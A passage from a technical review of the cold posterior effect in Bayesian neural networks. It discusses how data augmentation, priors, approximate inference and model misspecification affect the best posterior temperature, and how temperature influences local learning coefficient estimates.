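But T = 1/K is right only if the versions are independent evidence. If all K versions were identical, they would provide only as much evidence as one example, and T = 1 would be correct. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022) worked out the cases between these extremes in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

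Their simplest case is estimating a mean from n measurements with noise variance σ². They make B copies of each measurement and add fresh noise of variance τ² to every copy. Copies of the same measurement share its original error, so they are correlated. Treating all Bn copies as independent makes the posterior too narrow, and Bachmann and colleagues prove that likelihood tempering corrects this exactly at

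T* = (τ² + Bσ²) / (τ² + σ²)

With B = 10 and both variances equal to 1, T* is 5.5, so the ten copies have an effective sample size of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. This temperature is warm because the calculation counts every copy in full before tempering. Most samplers count only the n originals, and on that scale the same posterior has a temperature of 5.5/10 = 0.55, which is cold.

The theorem is about counting and does not show that augmentation adds information. In this example augmentation removes information, because the ten noisy copies together give a precision of 0.91, while the original measurement gives 1. Augmenting photographs helps because it uses the researcher's knowledge that a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

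For regression, Bachmann and colleagues show that the correlation between copies depends on how much the true function's output changes when the input is altered. If the output does not change, the copies are redundant and T = 1 is correct on the usual scale. A testable prediction is that a network already insensitive to an alteration should need less cooling when researchers add that alteration to the training data.

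They tested this with group convolutions, which make a network nearly insensitive to reflections and quarter turns. Adding quarter turns to the training data made the best temperature much colder for a standard ResNet-20 but barely changed it for the group-convolution version. For a network even less sensitive to these transformations, trained with only reflections and quarter turns as augmentations, T = 1 on the usual scale was almost as good as the best temperature. Adding random rotations of 10°, which the architecture does not handle, moved the best temperature well away from 1. This is strong evidence because the team varied the theory's proposed cause and the best temperature moved as predicted.

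Kapoor's team found a similar pattern by varying the augmentation. Judged by test log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, the best temperatures were:

| Augmentation | Approximate K | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 1 |
| Random crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, a very diverse mixture of alterations | Not estimated | 0.0001 or lower |

Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, object that augmentation can make cooling beneficial even when the likelihood is valid. The usual method averages log-probabilities over the augmented versions of an image, which gives class probabilities that do not add up to one. Nabarro's team instead averages the network's outputs before taking the logarithm, which gives a proper distribution over labels.

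One can average either the probabilities or the logits across versions of an image. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of (10, −10) for one version and (−1, 1) for another. Averaging the logits gives (4.5, −4.5), which puts the probability of the first class above 99.9%. Averaging the probabilities gives only about 56%. Averaging probabilities therefore penalises a network for inconsistent predictions across versions much more than averaging logits does.

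Nabarro and colleagues tried averaging logits and averaging probabilities with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using eight versions of each image. In some runs the eight versions were fixed in advance, so the team could compute the likelihood exactly. In others the sampler drew new versions each time, which gave a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Cooling helped in every combination except averaging logits over fixed versions, which performed by far the worst of the four. The best result came from averaging probabilities over new versions at T = 0.001.

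An invalid likelihood therefore does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. Nabarro's team also argues that because augmentation improves predictions, the model with augmentation is closer to the truth, so we learn little from the effect's absence without augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data poorly, since nobody labels an image by considering all its altered versions. Bachmann's team similarly objects that the averaging model treats the altered versions as hidden causes of the original image, when the original comes first.

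These replies are persuasive but incomplete. Nabarro's likelihood still counts one label per image and cannot represent near-certainty that the label is right. It could therefore be valid and still overestimate label noise. But that would not explain why the effect was largely absent when Nabarro's team trained without augmentation. Augmentation may make the training set harder to fit, so that a weak likelihood does more harm. Consistent with this, Kapoor's team found that augmentation worsened the fit to the original training images across a wide range of temperatures.

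### The prior over weights

A bad prior can also make cooling useful. Full tempering changes how much volume matters, but not which setting of the weights is most probable. At T = 1, a huge region of mediocre networks can have more total probability than a small region of good ones, and cooling shifts probability back towards the peak. A prior that spread less probability over mediocre networks would make cooling unnecessary.

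*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) looked for better priors by examining the weights of networks trained by SGD without any prior. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with more values very close to zero and more very large ones. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter tended to be similar. The paper then compared priors based on each pattern with the standard Gaussian, running five chains at each temperature.

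Heavy-tailed priors improved the accuracy and log-likelihood of fully connected networks at T = 1 on handwritten digits and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They also removed or reversed the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, they reduced the effect but generally made predictions worse. Priors with correlated weights improved ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but they helped most at low temperatures, so the cold posterior effect grew.

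A better prior can therefore make the effect larger, which weakens the case that the prior explains the CIFAR-10 results. Fortuin and colleagues note that a prior they did not try might still remove the effect. They also found that the ResNet effect almost vanished without data augmentation. The fully connected result is itself small, as Kapoor and colleagues put the gain from cooling on FashionMNIST at about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy.

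Marek and colleagues designed a prior to favour confident predictions. They first showed that changing the width of a Gaussian prior does not achieve this. A wider prior makes randomly drawn networks more confident, but after training on CIFAR-10, the posterior at T = 1 had low confidence at every width they tried. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from its prior were guessing at random.

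A prior on the network's predictions for the training images can reproduce the cold likelihood. For each image, the prior includes a factor equal to the network's highest class probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. If the highest class is also the labelled one, multiplying this factor by the ordinary likelihood gives p(y | x, θ)^(1/T), which is the cold likelihood. The prior favours networks that assign a high probability to one class, without using the labels.

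Marek's team proves that a "confidence prior" combined with the ordinary likelihood approaches a cold likelihood as the temperature falls, but the prior has so many local maxima that sampling from it is almost impossible. A Dirichlet prior that favours confident predictions has a density that grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, and because weights can be arbitrarily large, its total probability is infinite. The team's practical solution, DirClip, caps this density. At T = 1, DirClip nearly matches a cold posterior, although the sampler sometimes has to start from an already trained network to remain stable.

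With the DirClip prior, a valid Bayesian model can predict almost as well as a cold posterior. This does not show that the Gaussian prior caused the cold posterior effect, because a prior that favors confident predictions can also compensate for a likelihood that overstates uncertainty.

### Approximate inference

The cold posterior effect may also come from a poor approximation of the posterior rather than a flaw in the model. Mean-field variational inference, which treats the parameters as independent, has a reputation for giving too little uncertainty, but it can also give too much, as the last section mentioned. Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression with a prior that is equally wide in all directions, the mean-field approximation's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact posterior's.

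Suppose, for example, a regression has P parameters, each with a prior variance of 1, and within each input all P coordinates are equal. The data then constrain only one direction in parameter space. If they add a precision of 99 in that direction, the exact posterior variance there is 1/100, and it stays at 1 in every perpendicular direction. A mean-field approximation cannot represent this because the constrained direction is a mixture of all the parameters. It divides the added precision equally among them, so each parameter gets a variance of 1/(1 + 99/P).

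| | P = 2 | P = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact variance along the data | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean-field variance along the data | 0.020 | 0.91 |
| Temperature that corrects it along the data | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Temperature that corrects it at right angles to the data | 50 | 1.1 |

With 1,024 parameters, the data have almost no effect on the approximation's uncertainty. Cooling to a temperature of about 0.011 gives the correct variance for new inputs similar to the training data. For inputs at right angles to the training inputs, the variance is too small and correcting it requires a temperature above 1, so no single temperature is correct for all inputs.

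The team found the same pattern on real regression datasets, using a linear model with 500 fixed nonlinear features. For test data resembling the training data, the mean-field predictions were closest to the exact ones at T below 1. For test data from a different distribution, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. On a simple sine curve, a network with layers of 512 units gave much wider uncertainty intervals than one with layers of 16, although both fitted the data reasonably well.

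This explanation is convincing for much of the tempering in variational inference, where the prior and likelihood can both be correct. It does not apply directly to the samplers behind the best-known cold posterior results, since they do not treat parameters as independent. Those samplers have their own errors, such as minibatch noise, but poor inference cannot be the only cause of the effect, because Adlam and colleagues produced it in regression with an exact posterior.

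### Producing the effect from one cause at a time

Noci and colleagues tried to isolate the roles of curation, augmentation and the prior in the cold posterior effect. They used ResNet-20 and the original study's sampler, with six temperatures from 0.001 to 1 and three random seeds. They had found no effect on the full SVHN and CIFAR-10 datasets without augmentation, so they could add one possible cause and see whether the effect appeared.

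Augmentation produced the cold posterior effect on both datasets. To simulate curation, the team trained a network to act as the labeller, drew S labels for each image from the network's predicted probabilities, and kept the image only if all S agreed. Cooling helped when they curated both the training and test sets, but not when they curated only the training set. Aitchison's simulations had already suggested this, since the best temperature stayed near 1 when he tested on all inputs, including those the labellers had disagreed about. So in these simulations, cooling helped because the test images were easy and extra confidence on them was usually justified.

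To test the prior's role, Noci's team trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation and with the same number of gradient updates for each. The log-likelihood is a sum over images while the log-prior stays fixed, so the prior has more influence on a small subset. The number of labellers per image does not change, so the curation theory predicts the same best temperature at every size. Cooling helped more on the smaller subsets. The team attributed this to the prior and concluded that the effect is unlikely to have a single cause or a simple fix.

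The subset results are weaker evidence against the prior as a cause than against curation. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a very small dataset leaves some directions in parameter space almost unconstrained, which may affect the results. They also argue that curation, augmentation and the prior all matter because each changes how much label noise the model assumes relative to the true amount.

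One of Noci's smaller experiments is hard to explain that way. The team drew points from two overlapping clusters and trained a network with one hidden layer to separate them, computing every gradient on the full dataset. The ideal boundary is a straight line, but even that line misclassifies about 8% of points because the clusters overlap. Cooling still helped despite the noisy labels, and it helped more with less data. With 32 points, the boundary was visibly simpler at T = 0.01 than at T = 1, which suggests that the Gaussian prior gave too much weight to complicated functions.

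## What the best temperature says about misspecification

The explanations in the last section start from a flaw in the model and end with a cold best temperature. Many papers also reason in the other direction and treat a cold best temperature as evidence of a flaw. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If the prior and likelihood are correct and inference is exact, the posterior at T = 1 predicts best on average.
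2. Inference was accurate.
3. A posterior with T below 1 predicted better.
4. So the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

The opening premise is a theorem. Suppose that θ is drawn at random from the prior, and that the training data and a test outcome y come from the likelihood. Then the posterior predictive is the exact distribution of y given the training data. Predicting with any other distribution lowers the log score, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is never negative. So no tempered posterior can do better on average. It is much less certain that inference is accurate, as the dispute over samplers showed.

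### What "on average" leaves out

The average in the theorem runs over parameters drawn from the prior and over datasets, but a researcher has one dataset from one true process. The earlier example of 100 measurements with noise variance 1 and prior N(0, 1) shows how much this matters. The fully tempered posterior has some mean m and variance T/101, so the prediction for the next measurement has mean m and variance 1 + T/101. The true distribution has mean θ and variance 1. A little algebra shows that the expected log score is best when the predicted variance equals 1 + (θ − m)², which makes the best temperature for this particular dataset

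T* = 101 (θ − m)²

If the model is correct, θ − m has variance 1/101, so T* averages 1. But T* is the square of a standard Gaussian variable, so it is below 1 about 68% of the time. Even with a correct model and exact inference, some cold posterior performs better than the Bayesian one on about two datasets out of three. T = 1 still performs best on average because overconfidence does more harm on the datasets where m is far from θ.

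This effect is too small to explain the results on image benchmarks. Even if m is exactly right, cooling to zero improves the log score by only about 0.00002 per prediction. Luck also averages out over parameters. With 1,000 separate quantities like θ, each with its own 100 measurements, and one shared temperature, T* would usually fall between 0.91 and 1.09, and a value of 0.01 would be extremely unlikely.

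A correct prior is harder to define for a single dataset. CIFAR-10 has one true relation between images and labels, so a prior can be correct only in the sense that this relation looks like a typical draw from it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, ran a regression with a correct likelihood. Standard Bayes predicted at least as well as any alternative when they drew the true coefficients from the prior, but a warm posterior predicted much better when the coefficients came from a distribution with a variance 1,000 times smaller than the prior's.

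### Cold posteriors and underfitting

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* that misspecification leads to a cold posterior effect only when it makes the Bayesian posterior underfit. Their proof, which Zhang (2024) also gives in the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, uses likelihood tempering. It compares the test loss of the posterior predictive with the average training loss of individual networks sampled from the posterior.

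The likelihood-tempered posterior p_β(θ) is proportional to p(θ) exp(−βL(θ)). Write E_β for an average over it. Raising β slightly changes the weight on each θ at the rate

dp_β(θ)/dβ = p_β(θ) (E_β[L] − L(θ))

Networks with a below-average loss gain weight and the others lose it. Multiplying both sides by L(θ) and integrating over θ gives

dE_β[L]/dβ = E_β[L]² − E_β[L²] = −Var_β(L)

A variance is never negative, so cooling lowers the average training loss whenever the sampled networks differ in training loss. If cooling also lowers the test loss, a slightly colder posterior does better on both training and test data, which is how Zhang and colleagues define underfitting.

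The theorem is close to a restatement of the cold posterior effect. Cooling lowers the training loss for every model, so the only real evidence of underfitting is the improvement on test data, which is the effect itself. The theorem is still useful because it rules out explanations in which the Bayesian posterior fits the training data too closely. However, it covers only small steps away from T = 1, so it would miss a posterior that predicts worse at T = 0.9 but better at T = 0.01. Under full tempering, the same algebra shows that cooling always lowers the average energy, but the energy includes the prior, so the training loss alone could in principle rise.

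A second result in the thesis describes when T = 1 is right for a given dataset. Suppose we add one fresh example and update the posterior. The average change in the sampled networks' loss on the old training data equals the derivative of the test loss with respect to β. So cooling helps exactly when one more example would, on average, improve the fit to the old data. A fresh example narrows the posterior, which tends to improve that fit, but it also pulls the networks away from the noise in the old data, which worsens the fit. With a correct model, these two effects cancel on average at T = 1. When they cancel for the actual dataset, a small change in temperature doesn't affect the test loss.

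Zhang also reports that larger models underfit less and show a weaker effect, whereas Wenzel's fully connected networks needed colder posteriors as they grew. Both could be true, because a larger network can fit the data more closely, but its posterior may also contain many more mediocre networks.

### A tempered posterior as another model's posterior

Zhang and colleagues answer Wenzel's objection that a tempered likelihood is not a valid one by showing that every likelihood-tempered posterior is the exact posterior of a different model. Let c(x, θ) be the sum of p(y | x, θ)^β over the labels. Dividing the tempered likelihood of each example by c gives a proper likelihood, and multiplying the prior by c for every training input cancels the change:

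new likelihood = p(y | x, θ)^β / c(x, θ)

new prior ∝ p(θ) × c(x₁, θ) × … × c(xₙ, θ)

In the earlier example with T = 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, c = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. For a network that is undecided between the classes, c = 0.5. The new prior therefore favours the confident network by a factor of 1.36 for each such input, whatever the input's label, and by a factor of about 470 over 20 such inputs.

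The mathematics is right, but it does not make tempering fully Bayesian in practice. The new prior changes with each training input, so it is not a belief that anyone held before collecting the data. The new model should also predict with the new likelihood, but most cold posterior experiments sample from the tempered posterior and then predict with the original likelihood, which mixes two models. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* compared the two ways of predicting. The new likelihood generally gave better log scores on the three regression datasets and MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

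The equivalence also holds at every temperature, so it is no evidence that the best temperature corresponds to the true model. It also can't show whether the likelihood or the prior is misspecified, because there are many ways to divide the product p(D | θ)^β p(θ) into a likelihood and a prior. Marek's confidence prior changes only the prior, while Zhang and colleagues change both.

Some researchers nevertheless use tempering instead of fixing the model. In *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference*, Farris (2026) relies on this equivalence to justify a fully tempered posterior in materials science. The model predicts the thermodynamic properties of platinum from four physical parameters, and four more describe the noise. Farris chose T = 0.24 because the Fisher information, here a measure of how sharply the posterior responds to T, peaked there. The colder posterior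 matched the measured thermal expansion much more closely. But Farris had used these same measurements to fit the model, and lowering T normally improves that fit. Farris also acknowledges that the assumption of Gaussian errors is clearly wrong for one of the four datasets, a problem that setting T to 0.24 neither revealed nor corrected.

### The PAC-Bayes objection

*The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) argues that temperature does not simply correct a wrong prior or likelihood. It starts from the point that Bayes' rule describes which parameters are plausible, while researchers judge the posterior by how well it performs on new data. A PAC-Bayes bound addresses that performance directly and does not single out T = 1.

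This does not contradict the theorem that T = 1 is optimal for a correct model. The theorem averages over true processes drawn from the prior, while a PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for whatever process produced the data, even one that the prior makes very unlikely. Someone who doubts that CIFAR-10 is a typical draw from a Gaussian prior over weights therefore has no reason to expect T = 1 to be optimal.

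They then derived a bound for a simplified network that is linear in its parameters near the trained solution. If temperature only corrected the assumed noise, it should only rescale the noise variance in the bound, but it also interacts with the prior variance, the curvature of the loss at the trained solution, and other properties of the data and network. The right temperature could therefore depend on which solution training found.

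To test this, Pitas and Arbel trained ten networks on each of four image datasets, ensuring that the ten had similar training and test errors. They placed a Gaussian approximation to the posterior around each network. With the data, prior and temperature fixed, test error varied considerably across the ten approximations at some temperatures. It barely varied at the extremes, where every approximation had either collapsed onto its trained network or spread so widely that its predictions were random guesses. Label noise could not explain the variation because it was the same throughout.

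The experiment is good evidence that a best temperature partly reflects the approximation. The exact posterior does not depend on which network training found, so the variation in best temperature across the ten networks comes from approximating it around a single solution. The experiment is weaker evidence against misspecification as a cause, because all ten networks could need cooling if the likelihood overstates label noise, and still differ in how much. The bound is also only an upper limit on the loss, and if it is loose, the temperature that minimises it may not minimise the loss.

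### Misspecification that needs a warm posterior

A wrong model can also make the best temperature warm. Zhang gives an example of linear regression in which a wrong likelihood makes the exact posterior overfit, so warming improves its predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen studied a more surprising case in which overfitting came from data points that were too easy.

A fair coin toss determined each data point. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1 and y was noise around zero. On tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The correct curve is the flat line y = 0, and half the points lie on it. The model could use polynomials up to degree 50, and its likelihood assumed the same amount of noise at every x. With 100 points, standard Bayes overfitted badly, while a posterior with β of about 0.4, or T = 2.5, predicted well. Standard Bayes also predicted well without the points at the origin.

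In the main experiment, the model could use up to 50 independent inputs, only four of which mattered. With fewer than about 100 data points, the squared error of standard Bayes was about three times that of the best linear model. When the model could use up to 100 inputs, the gap persisted with more data.

The average of many wiggly curves gave a very narrow prediction at x = 0, and so a very high probability density to the points at the origin. This gain outweighed the loss from inaccurate predictions elsewhere, so the average had a better log score than any single curve in the model, including the correct flat line, even though its squared error was poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If the prior and likelihood are correct, the probability that the average beats a curve drawn from the prior by K or more units of total log score is at most e^(−K). After about 90 data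 points, the lead was so large that this probability was below e^(−30). That lead is much more direct evidence of misspecification than a best temperature is.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses a temperature by testing each candidate on data it has not yet used:

1. Choose a grid of values of β from 1 downwards. Their main experiment used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each β, compute the likelihood-tempered posterior from the first i − 1 data points.
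3. Draw a single parameter setting from this posterior and find its expected log loss on point i, averaging over all possible draws.
4. Repeat this for every i and add up the losses.
5. Choose the β with the smallest total, or the largest such β if there is a tie.

SafeBayes computes each model's log loss before averaging, which prevents hypercompression from hiding bad curves. Suppose two equally weighted models give an observed outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The posterior predictive probability is 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69. SafeBayes instead averages the two models' losses, 0.11 and 2.30, and gets 1.20. The two methods agree only if the posterior is concentrated on models that make the same predictions. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose β using the log loss of the posterior predictive, they got values near 1 and no improvement.

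SafeBayes did well throughout the main experiment and lost little when the model was correct. But it searches only T ≥ 1, so it cannot select a cold posterior. Its convergence theorem applies to the average of the posteriors from all n steps and assumes that the ratio between any two models' densities is bounded, which is not true in this regression. SafeBayes also needs a new posterior for every data point at every β. This takes little compute when the posterior has a formula, but it is infeasible for a neural network whose posterior must be sampled.

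The best temperature can also move from warm to cold within one family of models. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* analyses a generative model that can be solved exactly when the data have very many dimensions, and finds that an ensemble drawn from the posterior can work best at a temperature other than T = 1. The theory agrees qualitatively with the generative adversarial network experiment described earlier, in which the best temperature went from warm to cold as the prior narrowed. This shift fits the underfitting account if a narrow prior constrains the model too much and a wide prior constrains it too little.

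In the solvable model, temperature can affect the parameters abruptly. Let γ be the strength of the prior's pull towards zero and c the strength of the main pattern in the data. If γ is larger than c, the parameters line up with that pattern only when the temperature T is below c²/γ. With c = 1 and γ = 2, the threshold is 0.5, so at T = 1 the parameters do not line up with the pattern at all. Even below the threshold, samples remain almost random until the prior weakens too.

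### Different scores have different best temperatures

The best temperature depends on how predictions are scored. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, standard Bayes is the right choice for log loss, but a warm posterior is right for squared error. Pitas and Arbel found the same dependence on the score in image classifiers. Accuracy was almost always best at the coldest temperatures, where the posterior is effectively one trained network. Log-likelihood was best with a cold posterior, a warm one or T = 1, depending on the dataset. Some intermediate temperatures improved calibration but usually reduced accuracy.

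This helps explain why deep learning researchers tend to recommend cooling the posterior, while statisticians working on generalised Bayesian methods tend to recommend warming it. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* points out that deep learning researchers mostly want good predictions from large networks trained on big, nearly noiseless datasets. The statisticians want calibrated uncertainty and robustness, usually with smaller models and noisier data. Neither group's results refute the other's, because their goals and settings differ.

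### Why temperature may stop mattering

For many statistical models, temperature has almost no effect on predictions once there is enough data. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves this for likelihood tempering, even when the model is misspecified. As data accumulate, the posterior at any fixed temperature concentrates around a single best parameter value. Its predictions then approach the predictions made with that value alone, so the posterior's width no longer matters.

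In 1,000 datasets simulated from a Gaussian, with β varied from 0.01 to 100, the predictions hardly changed once β exceeded roughly 1/√n. Temperature did matter in small samples. If a coin lands heads on its first three tosses, for instance, the limit T = 0 predicts heads on every later toss, and any warmer posterior is safer.

A flat curve also means that tempering cannot repair a wrong model. If the best single parameter value gives badly calibrated predictions, every temperature gives the same bad calibration in a large sample. If T = 1 predicts as well as every other temperature, we can't tell from that whether the model is correct.

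McLatchie and colleagues state that Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's assumptions, because different parameter values can compute the same function and the posterior does not concentrate on one value. A large effect of temperature even with 50,000 images suggests that the posterior is still spread over networks that make different predictions.

A formula from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies such models, shows what else could happen. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* quotes a result by Sumio Watanabe for the test loss averaged over datasets of size n:

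test loss ≈ loss of the best single parameter + [(λ − ν)/β + ν] / n

Here λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of the model's complexity, and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the log-likelihood of each example varies across the posterior. In a classical model with d parameters and a correct likelihood, both equal d/2. The β then cancels, leaving d/2n, which doesn't depend on temperature, as in the theorem above.

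In a neural network λ and ν can differ, and ν can change with β in ways that nobody has worked out. Suppose λ = 5 and ν stays at 3. The bracket is 5 at T = 1 but 3.2 at T = 0.1, so cooling helps. Under the formula, this can happen even when the model is correct, and the paper accordingly warns that T = 1 is not always best in that case. The formula averages over datasets from one fixed truth, while the theorem that favours T = 1 also averages over truths drawn from the prior.

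### Choosing the temperature from data

The usual way to find a good temperature is to sample the posterior at several temperatures and compare the results on validation data. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* proposes a faster method, which uses ordinary training to adjust θ and β together to maximise the rescaled likelihood p(y | x, θ)^β / c(x, θ). Training stops when this likelihood no longer improves on validation data. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this took 35 minutes, and sampling the posterior at the chosen temperature took another 327 minutes. Sampling at ten temperatures would take 3,270 minutes.

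The chosen temperature matched the grid search's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without augmentation, but gave a slightly larger error than T = 1 on the concrete dataset. The method sets β by how confidently a network can predict labels, so its success on images gives some support to the view that cold posteriors correct an overestimate of label noise. This support is only indirect, because the method would work equally well if confidence were useful for another reason.

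Ray and colleagues studied how choosing β from the data affects the posterior. They simulated regressions that left out an important input and compared five methods for choosing β on datasets of n = 100, 1,000 and 5,000 points. β settled near a constant under SafeBayes and ordinary cross-validation with squared error. When they cross-validated the posterior predictive's log score instead, β shrank roughly as 1/n, so the effective sample size nβ stopped growing as the data grew.

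A likely reason is that the omitted input acts as extra noise. The model assumed a noise variance of 1, but without that input the errors had a variance of 2. Raising the temperature increased parameter uncertainty until it made up for the missing variance and the predictions were wide enough. This improved the log score, but it also made the posterior very wide for coefficients that had been estimated well from thousands of observations.

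Choosing β by the log score or by a single train-test split was also unstable. β could go to infinity on some datasets and towards zero on others from the same process. The January 2026 guarantees cover these cases, because the two thresholds described earlier, 1/n for the posterior's shape and 1/√n for its mean, apply no matter how β depends on the data. If β grows without limit, the posterior collapses onto the maximum-likelihood estimate.

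These results describe the posterior once we know how the chosen β behaves. They do not guarantee that a selection method will find the temperature that gives the best predictions, or cover neural networks.

### Changing the objective instead of the temperature

Tempering keeps the Bayesian objective and changes the price of moving away from the prior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) changes how the objective measures fit. For a distribution q over parameters, the Bayesian objective averages the log loss of the individual models:

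−Σ E_q[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

The predictively oriented version averages the models' probabilities before taking the logarithm:

−Σ log E_q[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only available models give heads a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, and 55 of 100 tosses land heads. With equal prior weights, the Bayesian posterior favours the 0.8 model by about a million to one and predicts heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.8. The new objective gives that model a weight of about 0.58 and predicts heads with a probability of about 0.55. A tempered posterior would need a temperature of about 41 to match the new objective's prediction. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, it would need a temperature of about 4,200, so no fixed temperature corrects this error.

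*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* shows that with unlimited data, its objective settles on a single parameter value only if the model is correct. Otherwise it generally keeps a mixture of values that predicts better than any single value. Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) summarise the main theorems in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*. With enough data, these posteriors predict as well as Bayesian ones when the model is correct and better when it is not. Their predictions are also well calibrated if some mixture of the available models reproduces the true distribution.

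The objective has two drawbacks. In the coin example, the mixture never narrows, however many tosses there are, so its width no longer measures epistemic uncertainty. The objective also rewards the kind of mixture that SafeBayes avoids, in which the average prediction has a good log score even though the individual members predict badly.

These posteriors are also difficult to compute. The weight on each parameter setting depends on the whole mixture, so researchers can't use standard samplers and instead train a group of interacting models. Lin and colleagues show that a model that explains an example worse than the others gets almost no training signal from it and can stay stuck. In a simple logistic regression, 128 models failed to converge after ten million steps. Giving the ordinary Bayesian measure of fit a 1% share of the objective made every run converge within about 100,000 steps,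 with only 32 models.

They also trained groups of small add-on modules for four language models. A small Bayesian share improved the held-out log loss of the combined predictions on all four. These runs used so little noise that they were closer to optimisation than to sampling, so they do not test the full posterior on a language model. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) instead offers an approximation whose density can be computed at any point, which makes ordinary sampling possible.

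### What a best temperature identifies

If inference is accurate and cooling gives a large gain over many test examples, the posterior probably puts too much weight on networks that predict poorly by the chosen score. This finding is useful for prediction, but it is weaker evidence of misspecification, partly because few people believed that a Gaussian prior over weights was literally true. It would be more useful to know which assumption causes the harm, but that can't be identified from the best temperature alone, because an overestimate of label noise, a poor prior and a crude approximation can all lead to the same cold temperature.

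A likelihood with its noise level set too high lowers the best temperature, while a prior whose typical coefficients are much larger than the true ones can raise it. A model with both errors might predict best at exactly T = 1, because the two effects can cancel.

Experiments that change one assumption at a time are much more informative than a temperature sweep on a single fixed model, which doesn't identify a cause. Bachmann's team could identify one in its experiment with quarter turns because it knew what it had changed.

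## How temperature changes measured complexity

Researchers can choose a temperature for prediction by comparing results on held-out data, but they can't test complexity measurements this way because nobody knows the true complexity of a trained nonlinear network. For those measurements, they choose a temperature from theory or because the sampler is stable there, and both methods lead to warm posteriors. On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues got their best predictions below T = 0.1, while the standard complexity measurement on the same 50,000 images uses a T of about 10.8. Researchers use much higher temperatures for large language models.

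### Complexity as volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely one has to set a network's parameters to keep its loss low. Let w* be a trained network's parameters, sitting at a local minimum of the loss. L(w) is now the average loss per example, so the total loss of the earlier sections is nL(w). V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of L(w*). As ε shrinks towards zero,

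V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and when it equals 1 the logarithmic factor disappears. Halving a small tolerance then divides the volume by 2^λ, so describing the network to the tighter tolerance takes λ more bits. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this definition from Watanabe's learning coefficient, which describes all of parameter space rather than the region around one solution.

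With a single parameter w and a loss of w², a setting is within the tolerance ε if |w| is below ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, |w| must be below ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A parameter that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. This is why λ is d/2 in a classical model with d parameters, and lower in a neural network.

Greater curvature does not change λ. A loss of 1000w² also has λ = 1/2, because the factor of 1000 changes only the constant c. For this reason, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) warns against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a valley. But the definition holds in the limit as ε goes to zero, and every real measurement stops at a finite ε set by the temperature.

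### The estimator and its usual temperatures

Nobody can compute the volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample networks near w* and check how much worse they are. The samples come from a likelihood-tempered posterior with a term that pulls them back to the trained network:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² )

The localization strength γ acts like a Gaussian prior centred on w* with variance 1/γ. The estimate is

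λ̂ = nβ ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

where E is the average over the samples. If the estimate is right, the sampled networks have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so nβ sets the tolerance at which the researcher looks. A warmer posterior means a looser tolerance.

Watanabe sets β = 1/log n because this makes two quantities approximately equal when n is large. The first is the negative logarithm of the ordinary posterior's normalising constant, which is close to nL(w*) + λ log n. The second is the average total loss at inverse temperature β, which is close to nL(w*) + λ/β. For n = 50,000, this choice gives T ≈ 10.8 and nβ ≈ 4,620. Chen and Murfet (2025) point out in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that the choice is not unique even in theory, since Watanabe's theorem also covers other constants divided by log n.

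Lau and colleagues estimated the complexity of ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10, using β = 1/log n and γ = 1. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Training loss could not be used to distinguish most of these networks because it had reached zero. The researchers had no true values to check the estimates against, so they compared the estimates only with each other.

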